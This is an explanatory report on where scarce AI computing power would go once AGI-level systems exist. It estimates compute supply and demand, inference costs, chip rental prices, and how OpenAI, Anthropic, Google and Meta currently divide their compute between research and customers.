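# Where scarce computing power would go after AGI-level AI

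## What is being allocated, and what counts as a more ambitious project?

Today's AI systems run on specialised chips, tens of thousands of which are housed together in large data centres. Developers need these chips both to build a system and to run it every time somebody uses it. This resource is usually called compute, which means the capacity of AI chips to do calculations, together with the data centres and power that run them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that new capacity doubles every nine months, but at any given time only the chips already installed can be used.

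Suppose AI systems could do most expert work. Their owners could use them to answer customers' questions, handle a law firm's paperwork, look for cancer drugs or design stronger AI, and each use would leave fewer chips for the others. People disagree about where the chips would go, partly over economics and politics and partly because they use the same words for different things.

### Measuring compute

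AI chips differ a good deal in computing power, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's H100, the standard data-centre chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second on paper by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, counts as about 0.66 of an H100, and Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53.

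Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025. One million would be enough for dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. The estimate is loose, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, because Epoch AI had to infer OpenAI's chips from the electrical power OpenAI said they draw (1.9 gigawatts).

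H100-equivalents are fine for comparing two companies' fleets but rougher for counting AI workers, because they measure only arithmetic. A chip that is writing text often spends its time waiting for memory, since it must keep fetching the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, therefore switches to memory speed to estimate how many AI researchers a company could run. Its hypothetical 2027 inference chip equals 100 H100s in arithmetic and 200 in memory speed.

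An hour of a chip's time can't be stored, and an hour spent on one job can't be spent on another. Epoch AI applies this rule when it leaves the chips Google rents to Anthropic out of its total for Google DeepMind, Google's own AI laboratory. One chip can process many users' requests in a batch, so some sharing is possible, but memory limits how much. Economists call the value of the best other use of a chip the opportunity cost of using it for a given job.

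Moving chips between jobs has limits too. A large training run needs chips wired closely together, so it may not be able to use the scattered sites that can handle customers' requests. Some of the chips that run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models belong to cloud companies that sell their own access to those models, so the developers may not be able to switch those chips to research.

### What the chips do

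Nearly all AI computing power goes to training or inference. Training adjusts a model's weights until the model performs well. Dean estimates that a single OpenAI training run in 2024 could have occupied 100,000 H100s for four months. Inference is running a trained model, whether for customers or inside the company. During inference, a language model processes text in tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word, and each token requires a roughly predictable amount of calculation.

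For the question of who gets the chips, a finer list is more useful.

| Use | What the chips do | What the owner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Run finished models for users | Fees, straight away |
| Training runs | Build or improve a model meant for use | A better model, months later |
| Experiments | Test research ideas, often at small scale | Better methods, if the idea works |
| Data generation | Have existing models write and grade material for later models to learn from | Better training runs |
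| Internal AI agents | Run models that do multi-step work for the company itself, such as writing code | Faster research, cheaper operations |
| Safety research | Look for ways to keep models doing what people intend | Fewer failures, including some that would hurt outsiders |
| Outside scientific work | Run models on problems in biology, physics or engineering | Discoveries, often years later and often shared |

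Capability research is all work meant to make models stronger: training runs, experiments, data generation and the agents that help with them. Experiment compute is the share of that work's computing power used to test ideas, as distinct from the final training run of a released model. The distinction matters because a company with good ideas but no spare chips can't find out which of them work.

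The boundaries between these uses are blurry. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies publish how they divide their compute, which requires classifying each use. They count work as capability research if it makes models any stronger, even if it also makes them safer. They separate out the customer traffic that a company later trains on, because the same computation brings in fees and helps improve the next model. They also keep separate entries for classifiers that monitor for misuse and for idle chips, such as spares and new racks not yet switched on. They acknowledge that a precise definition is hard to give.

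Internal agents are the hardest use to classify. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, every department at the company, including Legal and Recruiting, now uses the coding agent Codex as its main AI tool. An agent that drafts contracts runs on the same chips as one that debugs a training run, but only the debugging should be counted as capability research.

### What the system can do, and how many copies can run

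An AGI-level (artificial general intelligence) system is an AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that skilled people do, whatever it costs to run. Such a system might need a whole data centre to do the work of one good engineer, in which case it would change very little. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field.

How many workers' worth of labour a fleet of chips can supply is a separate matter, and the sum has three inputs:

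worker-equivalents = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per worker-equivalent

Take one million H100-equivalents, somewhat more than half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and give them all to AI workers.

The speed per chip depends heavily on the model. NVIDIA's *AI Inference* lists a benchmark in which 288 of the company's GB300 chips produced about 2.7 million tokens per second with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. That is about 9,400 per chip, or roughly 3,700 per H100-equivalent if a GB300 counts for about as much as a GB200. Dean's calculation for a far larger model, on his imagined 2027 chip, gives only about 200. An assumption of 1,000 is between these two figures.

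*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes that a worker produces 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 tokens per second. At that rate, one million chips generating 1,000 tokens per second each would supply ten million worker-equivalents at once.

If each task takes ten times more inference, each worker-equivalent uses 1,000 tokens per second, and the number that the same chips can run at the same speed drops to one million. Such an increase is quite plausible for the first systems to reach expert level, because developers can often get better answers from a model by having it reason for longer, check its work, or make several attempts and keep the best.

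| Case | Tokens per worker-equivalent in an 8-hour day | Worker-equivalents at once |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 2.9 million | 10 million |
| Ten times more inference per task | 29 million | 1 million |
| The same, with half the capacity kept free for busy periods | 29 million | 500,000 |

The system in the last row is as able as the one in the first, but its owner has a twentieth as many copies and would have to be much choosier about what they do.

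This result depends mainly on the number of tokens per human workday, which nobody has measured well. The essay *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* treats this as the quantity to track and suggests a benchmark from the low millions to the low tens of millions. The first two rows of the table span that range, so careful people could easily assume values that differ by a factor of ten.

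Published counts vary accordingly. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, compared the tokens that AI models process in a day with the tokens a person gets through by reading, thinking and writing. The piece, published by Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's total at about 7 million digital workers in the text and "tens of millions" in the summary. Five months later, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimated 6.8 million for the entire world. The two counts use different definitions of one worker. Denain and colleagues include only tasks that AI could already do, so their digital workers are not AGI-level systems.

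The count also depends on hours worked. The ten million above are workers on duty at any one moment. Because machines can run all 168 hours of the week, the same chips would do the work of 42 million people working 40-hour weeks.

Running a model faster also uses up capacity. In Dean's example, 1,000 of his imagined chips run one very large model. They could support either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each fast copy works thirty times quicker, but total output falls from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million. An owner might well accept that loss to solve an urgent problem whose steps have to come one after another, but someone selling routine office work would not.

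### Ambition, profit and value to society

In this report, an ambitious project is a use of compute whose payoff is large, uncertain and delayed. Examples include capability research and attempts to solve major scientific, medical or engineering problems. Running ten million AI bookkeepers would not count, even though it would take an enormous number of chips, because the payoff would be predictable and arrive every month.

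The most ambitious use of a chip is not necessarily the most profitable. SpaceX owns an AI developer, SpaceXAI, which could use every chip it can get. But in May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to the SpaceX share prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. SpaceX earns rent from the deal, but whether the chips are used for something ambitious depends on what Anthropic runs on them, so a sale of compute is weak evidence about its final use.

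The two also differ in when they earn money. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that customers pay for inference as they use it, whereas a company has to recover the cost of experiments and training from later profits on inference. Capability research may still turn out to be the most profitable use of all, but that depends on how good the next model is and how long rivals take to match it.

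Value to society is also a separate measure, because a price reflects only what buyers will pay. Doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve to slow resistance, for example, so a drug that is worth a great deal to the public may sell very little. A product can also earn more than it is worth to society. A stronger AI could make its developer rich while putting risks on people who never bought anything from the developer.

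A more ambitious project is not necessarily better for society. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, grants that more advanced AI could bring faster growth and new cures. But in August 2026 it proposed that if the automation of AI research passes set risk thresholds, policy should encourage companies to move compute and staff to other work, such as inference and new applications. If IFP is right, using a chip for ordinary work such as inference could at some point be worth more to society than using it to automate AI research.

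People who forecast where the compute would go tend to give one of four answers. Some expect it to go first to building stronger AI, because a better model makes every later use of the same chips more productive. In Dean's scenario, for example, the leading company delays releases during 2027 and uses its compute internally, though he calls that part of the forecast a best guess. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly reads Anthropic's share prospectus as a business plan centred on "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. Others expect broad automation first, since customers would pay immediately for a vast amount of ordinary work. A third group puts large scientific problems first, arguing that a cure for a major disease would be worth more than any quantity of routine labour. A fourth expects the chips to go to whatever states demand, because governments can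 outbid or overrule the companies once they see AI as a matter of national power.

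## Would compute still be scarce once such systems exist?

Compute would still be scarce in the strict sense, because using a chip for one task always means giving up another it could have run. But chips could become so plentiful that this sacrifice would be trivial, as it is with tap water in a rainy country. It would then hardly matter whether curing diseases, building stronger AI or doing the world's paperwork got the chips first.

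The size of the world's chip stock doesn't settle whether compute would still be scarce, because the amount of work each chip could do is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that perhaps 12 to 16 million of them were already running. At the ten worker-equivalents per chip assumed earlier, all 20 million could supply 200 million worker-equivalents at once, more than the whole American labour force. On the most demanding assumptions in the earlier table, they would supply 10 million.

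### The compute overhang

The case for abundance starts with the chips used for training. Training a leading model ties up a huge number of chips for months, and when it ends, those chips are free to run the model. Anyone with enough chips to make the first copy has enough to run a vast number of further copies, a situation known as the compute overhang. The 100,000 H100s Dean envisaged for a 2024 training run could, at the same rate, run a million worker-equivalents as soon as training finished. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has spoken of "millions" of copies, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) takes that estimate as his starting point in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*.

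In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that a company with one AI as good as its best engineer could copy it a million times, with its skills and judgment intact. The company could also copy whole teams that work well together and put the copies on a thousand projects. Companies now struggle to find and train such people, but Patel writes that in an automated firm "the marginal copy costs pennies".

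The stock of chips has also grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter. That is a tenth of what the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025. If the stock only triples each year, 20 million H100-equivalents would become 180 million in two years.

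### Why the first copies might be expensive

The size of the overhang depends on how many copies a given set of chips can run, and Ord gives a reason to expect fewer copies. Developers can make a system more capable by training it more or by using more compute on each answer, which is called inference. Ord cites an estimate that, within limits, multiplying inference compute by ten helps about as much as multiplying initial training compute by three to ten. If developers make the final gains to AGI-level performance by using 100 times more inference per task, Dean's chips would run 10,000 worker-equivalents instead of a million.

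The cost of each AI worker rises in proportion to the inference it uses. Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026. If one chip runs ten workers, each costs about 24 cents an hour. If each worker needs 100 times as much inference, it takes ten chips and costs $23.50 an hour, close to an ordinary office wage in a rich country. At 1,000 times as much, it costs $235 an hour, and hardly anyone would use it for routine work.

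Ord thinks the cost of running AGI-level systems, compared with the cost of human labor, could decide how abruptly they change the world. If they cost far less than people, their owners can deploy them immediately, make a large profit and spend it on more chips to run more copies. If they cost more than people, that loop can't start until the price falls. In the meantime, the systems might be more useful for demonstrations and safety research than for replacing workers.

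The strength of this argument depends on where the last gains needed to reach AGI come from. Ord wrote in October 2025, after reports that models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest improvements. If training keeps improving models as it used to, the first AGI-level systems could need little computing power to run.

Even if AGI-level systems need a lot of compute to run at first, developers may be able to reduce it by distillation, which means training a new model to give the same answers with less computation. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. To choose a move, it ran its neural network thousands of times in a search through possible continuations. Its developers then trained the network to predict what the search would choose, and repeated the process. After 40 days, the program had a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the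 best human players. Without the search, it still had a rating of 3,055, a professional's level, and used a tiny fraction of the compute per move.

Nobody had made this work for language models on a comparable scale when Ord wrote, and he lists several ways it could stall. Still, it seems relevant that AlphaGo Zero came to play at a human level with very little compute, while the best play available still required more compute for search.

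### How much one hard problem could use

Patel's essay argues that copies would be cheap, but that any role in which better decisions are worth enough to justify enormous amounts of inference would become expensive. He imagines an AI chief executive of Google and suggests that the company could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on running it. The money would pay for simulating how regulators and competitors might respond to each plan, closely reading every line of the company's code, and comparing thousands of strategies.

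At $2.35 an hour, an H100 costs about $20,600 a year, so $100 billion would rent 4.9 million of them. That is about a quarter of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, for one job at one company. (In practice an order that size would push the price up long before Google had filled it.)

Patel says he is only 25% sure that automated firms would work roughly this way. Ord points out that extra inference helps most when someone can check the answer objectively, as in mathematics and some kinds of programming, because the system can then make many attempts and keep the ones that work. Patel's example of corporate strategy fits this poorly, because a company would have to wait five years to check a five-year strategy. Simulating a thousand futures is only worth paying for if the simulations are good, and running more of them doesn't fix a bad model of how the regulator will behave.

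A better candidate would be a hard problem with a checkable answer, such as a proof or a chip design. Ord thinks it could make sense to spend 1,000 times more on such a problem than on a simple task. Current methods often reach a point beyond which more inference adds nothing, but researchers keep raising that point. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. So demand for chips is limited for any one problem and method, but those limits have been rising, and there are a great many problems.

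### Capacity and demand in 2026

None of this shows that demand would exceed supply. The most careful attempt to compare the two is Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which sets the number of tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce against the number of tokens people might want.

For the supply side, Epoch AI imagined running one model, the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.6, on all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that existed at the end of 2025. Together these made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. A rack of 72 chips serves many users at once, and the time it takes depends on two things that can happen in parallel: doing the arithmetic and moving data out of memory. Whichever takes longer sets the pace. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, a GB200 rack serving B users needs roughly

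time = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

The rack spends the 869 milliseconds reading the model's weights from memory, which it has to do once for every token of output, whether it serves one user or hundreds. Adding users therefore causes almost no delay at first. At about 870 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Beyond that point arithmetic is the limit, and each extra user makes everyone wait longer.

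Epoch AI then adjusted the theory to fit 111 real test runs, which brought the output of a rack down to about 400,000 tokens per second. Across all the racks, that gives 20 billion tokens per second for these fairly short requests. But a coding agent may have to process a large body of code and notes, and long inputs need more computation and memory. At 128,000 tokens of input, the same chips produce 500 million tokens per second, a fortieth as much.

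Estimates of demand are rougher. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about one million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers $300 of tokens a day, enough to buy 25 million tokens from Kimi K2.6. If the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily all used it at one of these rates, they would need about 200 million tokens per second at Meta's rate or 4 billion at Apple's. Epoch AI estimates that demand is growing about tenfold a year, based on the tokens that Google and other providers process, and that capacity is growing 3.4-fold.

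At those growth rates, the ratio of capacity to demand would shrink by a factor of 10 ÷ 3.4, or about 2.9, each year until demand overtook capacity.

| Input per request | Capacity, tokens per second | Time until low demand estimate exceeds it | Time until high demand estimate exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
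| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10 months | Already exceeded |

These dates would change with different inputs. Including the other 60% of the world's chips could push each date back by up to ten months, if none of those chips were needed for anything else. In a later estimate, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li finds that capacity for the long requests typical of agents grew much faster than the chips' raw arithmetic, which grew 2.6 times. Using a growth factor of 4.6 instead of 3.4 makes each wait about 40% longer, but demand still catches up.

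The tenfold growth in demand is the weakest number because it counts tokens from small models along with those from large ones, and Google's share includes many short search summaries. On Epoch AI's figures, existing chips could have used a trillion-parameter model to serve all the tokens the world was using, as long as the requests weren't too long. The comparison supports only a narrower claim, that a shortage would appear first in long, agent-like work on large models. An AGI-level system would presumably spend most of its time on that sort of work.

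### What chips rent for

Prices are a more direct test, because they rise when buyers want more chips than sellers have. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) tracks what companies pay to rent an H100 on a one-year contract. That price rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected it to fall, since Nvidia's newer chips do the same work for less. Some customers were renewing contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and buyers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

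Computer hardware doesn't usually become more expensive as it ages. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise largely to AI agents, and argues that if the tools return five to ten times what they cost, rents could go much higher before customers cut back. The firm sells this price data and helps arrange rentals, so it has a financial interest in the market. But its index draws on surveys of more than 100 buyers and sellers, and later figures from other sources are consistent with it.

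In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an hourly price of $2.74 in actual deals with specialist cloud companies and a median advertised price of $3.53. These two figures and the March figure come from different kinds of sample, so the rise since March is only approximate. Prices for newer chips moved in different directions. In the last week of November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour, up 4.7%, and the B300 at $10.85, down 5.7%. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated that month, still says demand exceeds supply.

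Sellers ration compute by contract as well as by price. *硅谷AI现状* ("The state of AI in Silicon Valley"), published by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reported in October that some cloud companies now want start-ups to sign for several years and pay up to 30% in advance. Anthropic has cut its customers' usage quotas at peak hours.

This shortage exists before AGI-level systems do, while AI still needs a good deal of human help. An AGI-level system would give people many more reasons to rent chips. But if investors overbuild before it arrives, there could be plenty of idle chips to run the first copies.

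### How far the leaders can outgrow everyone else

A company that built the first AGI-level system could outbid other users for existing chips instead of waiting for new ones. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute were using less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran smaller developers' models or systems such as those that choose posts and advertisements on social media. Buying out every other user would therefore give the five together a little more than twice the compute they had.

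They are already using up this room. Epoch AI illustrates how quickly with two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's stock triples. Their share after t years is

share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

which comes to 27% after one year, 47% after three and 84% after five. During the sixth year they would need more than all the chips in the world. The result is sensitive to small changes. If the world's stock grows 3.3 times a year, as Emberson finds, the share takes about 3.6 years to double instead of 2.4.

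Recent spending fits the illustration fairly well. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at 3x per year, and each dollar buys more computing power as chips improve. In a 2026 interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel discussed the possibility that two labs will soon control most of the world's compute, and that prices will rise if they outbid everyone else.

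Once the leaders have used up this room, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's chip output, and the industry is already stretched. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed, by the third quarter, the cash their businesses bring in. To keep quadrupling their compute, the leaders would need the industry's spending to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that means over $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

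AGI-level systems might do that, but money would not be the only obstacle. SemiAnalysis reports shortages of memory for AI chips and of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips. Contract prices for one common type of memory were on course to reach five times their year-earlier level in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies postponed or cancelled planned data centres. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, TSMC is spending up to $56 billion in 2026 to expand, and customers are asking for more.

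Electricity is a limit too, since AI already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state. Inference can use scattered sites more easily than training can, as Ord notes, so a shortage of grid connections would probably slow training more than inference.

An AGI-level system could help with some of this by designing better chips, planning a factory or filling in a permit application. But the definition covers only cognitive work, and people or machines still have to build the factory and the power line.

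### Which shortages would pass

A shortage of chips for ordinary work would probably pass within a few years. Suppose the first AGI-level systems need 100 times more inference than their owners would like. The world's computing capacity would grow 100-fold in 3.8 years at Epoch AI's growth rate of 3.4 times a year, or in three years at Li's rate of 4.6 times. Distillation and more efficient models would shorten the wait. Kimi K2.6, for example, came close to GPT-5's August 2025 score on Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, and it cost less than a seventh as much per token as GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model in spring 2026. The amount of ordinary work, such as bookkeeping, is also limited, so at some point there would be enough cheap AI to do it.

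Access to compute could stay uneven for longer. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. People elsewhere may therefore be short of chips while Americans have plenty.

Chips are most likely to stay scarce for work that keeps improving with more compute. A developer with ten times as many chips can test more ideas and train a larger model, so it has little reason to settle for the amount that seemed generous a year earlier. The same is true of scientific problems that longer searches can help solve. This scarcity would end only if extra compute stopped improving the results, or if something else, such as laboratory experiments or human approval, became the limit.

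Even a temporary shortage could matter a great deal, because it would come in the first few years after AGI-level systems appear. The systems' owners would have to decide then whether to use their chips to build stronger ones, and they couldn't wait until chips were plentiful.

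## How do AI companies divide their compute now?

The best evidence of how companies would use an AGI-level system is how they use their chips now, because nobody has yet had to make that decision. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly half or more of their compute budgets on research and model development, and most of the rest on serving customers. These figures come from news reports, a share prospectus and analysts' estimates, which don't all include the same things.

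### OpenAI

OpenAI doesn't publish how it divides its compute, so Epoch AI estimates the split from reported spending. It estimates that about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending went to research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, figures cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). Epoch AI also estimates that most of the 2024 research compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

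A rough calculation using chips instead of dollars gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If the fleet grew steadily, it averaged about 245,000 and supplied 2.9 million chip-months over the year. The training run in Dean's estimate, 100,000 H100s for four months, would have used 400,000 chip-months, or about 14% of the total. OpenAI would have needed nearly three such runs that year for final training to take half of its research compute.

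In 2025, OpenAI's compute split between research and inference for customers became roughly even. Media reports put its cloud bill that year at $16 billion, which would mean about $8 billion for each. Research still gained computing power because OpenAI had so many more chips. If each year's split is applied to the chips OpenAI had at the end of that year, research compute tripled from about 290,000 H100-equivalents to 870,000, while inference compute grew about ninefold, from about 100,000 to 870,000. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 bill.

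### Anthropic

The most detailed public accounts are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before a planned share sale. In passages that Gan cites, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", which its researchers, model builders, other staff and customers all share. It plans this pool "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

Gan therefore uses the financial statements to calculate that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. That leaves at least 62% and 73% for everything else, which includes free users, safety work and Anthropic's internal use as well as capability research, so the 73% is not all research. If free users and office tasks took 15% of the total, for instance, at least 58% would be left for research and model development.

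| Company and period | Share of compute spending | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 75% | Research and development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | Research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025, from press reports | About 60% | Research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025, from its accounts | At least 62% | Everything except paying customers |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026, from its accounts | At least 73% | Everything except paying customers |

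The press-based figure for Anthropic comes from Epoch AI's *company spending breakdown*, which starts from projections that The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2025. Anthropic then expected to lose $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies expenses of about $9.7 billion. It expected $4.1 billion of that to go to training. This estimate is similar to those in the later accounts for 2025.

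The research firm Sacra lists Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs as $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and $9.9 billion for the third quarter, which leaves $8.9 billion for the first half. If the 73% figure is right, at most 27% of that, or $2.4 billion, went to serving paying customers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts revenue over the same six months at $16.3 billion, so each dollar of compute for paying customers would have brought in at least $6.70.

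That is a remarkably high return, and some of it may come from how the accounts treat the cloud companies that sell access to Anthropic's models. Epoch AI thinks counting the chips these companies use to run the models would raise Anthropic's total by roughly 25%. If Anthropic gets revenue from those chips but leaves them out of its compute costs, the true return is lower.

Even so, Anthropic told investors that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. Its paying users noticed the shortage. In April 2026, *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) described heavy users of AI services who reached their limits after a few prompts and planned their workdays around when the limits reset.

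Gan concludes that Anthropic keeps some chips for research instead of using them to meet more of the demand for inference. It must therefore value a unit of research compute above the revenue the unit would earn from customers. This seems broadly right, but $6.70 is an average, so it is a poor guide to the revenue Anthropic gives up. If Anthropic raises usage limits, subscribers on a flat monthly fee may run many more requests without paying more, so one more chip serving customers could earn far less than the average.

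Anthropic's response to its compute shortage is better evidence. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5.0 billion, about half of its compute bill, on short-term contracts that cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Together with a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations, this turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic could have avoided the expensive contracts by cutting research or turning more customers away. It evidently thought that research and serving customers were both worth more than the higher price, at least for a while.

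Fast-growing budgets also make it easier for AI companies to avoid choosing between uses of compute. Epoch AI's Josh You finds that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026. OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year. When a budget quadruples, a use whose share falls from 38% to 27% still gets 2.8 times as much money. Both companies have so far been able to give every major use more compute each year, so they have only had to decide how much more each one gets.

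Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a finer breakdown of the company's research compute for a single week. From July 13 to 20, safety work took about 6% of research compute, and research that AI systems carried out themselves took about 12%, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Gan notes that the safety figure depends on best-effort labels, so it is more a rough estimate than an audited figure.

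### Google and Meta

Google and Meta own far more chips than OpenAI or Anthropic, but their frontier AI groups have to share them with large existing businesses.

Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, and perhaps four million of these were running. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which rents chips to other companies and runs Gemini models for business customers. Google DeepMind shares the other half with uses such as recommender systems, which choose what to show each user. Epoch AI's central estimate for DeepMind is 1.58 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.0 to 2.5 million, including compute for the Gemini models it supplies to customers. That is about 40% of the running chips, with a range from a quarter to nearly two thirds.

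Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought it divided its compute about equally between frontier AI and the recommender systems that keep people on Instagram. Later that year, Mark Zuckerberg promised his new AI group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, "industry-leading levels of compute", and Meta also began renting chips from other companies. Epoch AI considers it plausible that frontier AI's share has since grown. It estimates that the group had about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of 0.6 to 1.6 million.

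These shares include more than research, because both groups also run models for users. They show that a company can own an enormous number of chips, want to build stronger AI and still use half of its compute for advertising or cloud customers. Those businesses pay for the chips. A developer like Anthropic has fewer chips but no older business to supply, so it can use a larger share of them for research.

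### Who decides

AI companies decide how much compute to buy long before they decide how to divide it. Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year contracts that it signs well before the chips are ready. Rijo reports that by November 2026, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure.

Dividing the pool is a more flexible decision. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic spent years building to place each job on a suitable chip, whether from Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD. With a system like this, a company could in principle serve customers at busy hours and run experiments on the same chips at night. But Anthropic also warns investors that if its needs change, it may be left with unsuitable infrastructure.

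Anthropic tells investors that it is "first and foremost a research lab", which favours research when chips are short. But it also tells them that it is trying to earn more revenue per dollar spent on compute. That ratio fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third, and the quickest way to raise it would be to move chips from research to customers. Shareholders may press for this once Anthropic goes public.

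Research teams don't normally pay their employer for chips, so someone has to ration them, and the arguments can be bitter. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report by Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026), describes executives intervening personally and power struggles becoming more frequent.

Their main example is Noam Shazeer, a well-known researcher whom Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024 after he left to start a company. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. Shortly afterwards, he left for OpenAI. The timing suggests that the cut influenced his decision, though he may have had other reasons.

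华尔街见闻, drawing on foreign press reports, says that Google co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes steps in to move compute to projects he thinks are important. It also says that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had long been unhappy with how little compute some projects got.

Disputes like Shazeer's make it harder to assume that a company will put each chip where it is most valuable. Google has more AI chips than any other company, yet one of its most expensive researchers couldn't count on getting enough of them. The outcome seems to depend partly on whom a founder listens to. Managers may also give a star researcher more compute than his project deserves, because he might take his ideas to a competitor if they refuse. These disputes reveal little about the balance between research and paid work, since the project that wins may be research too.

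### Why SpaceX rents chips to a rival

Companies have to pay to use each other's chips. SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were bitter rivals, but SpaceX rents Anthropic the whole Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the newer Colossus 2. Forlini estimates that the deals the two companies made between May and October 2026 are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

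Suppose SpaceXAI expects an hour on one chip to add $2 to its future profits, and Anthropic expects the same hour to add $5 to its own. Any rent between $2 and $5 leaves both better off. Now suppose that a stronger Anthropic would also cost SpaceXAI $1 in lost business for each hour it rents out. The rent would have to be above $3, but a deal is still possible. It fails only if the damage from helping a rival is more than $3. (These numbers are invented, since neither company has published what it thinks a chip-hour is worth.)

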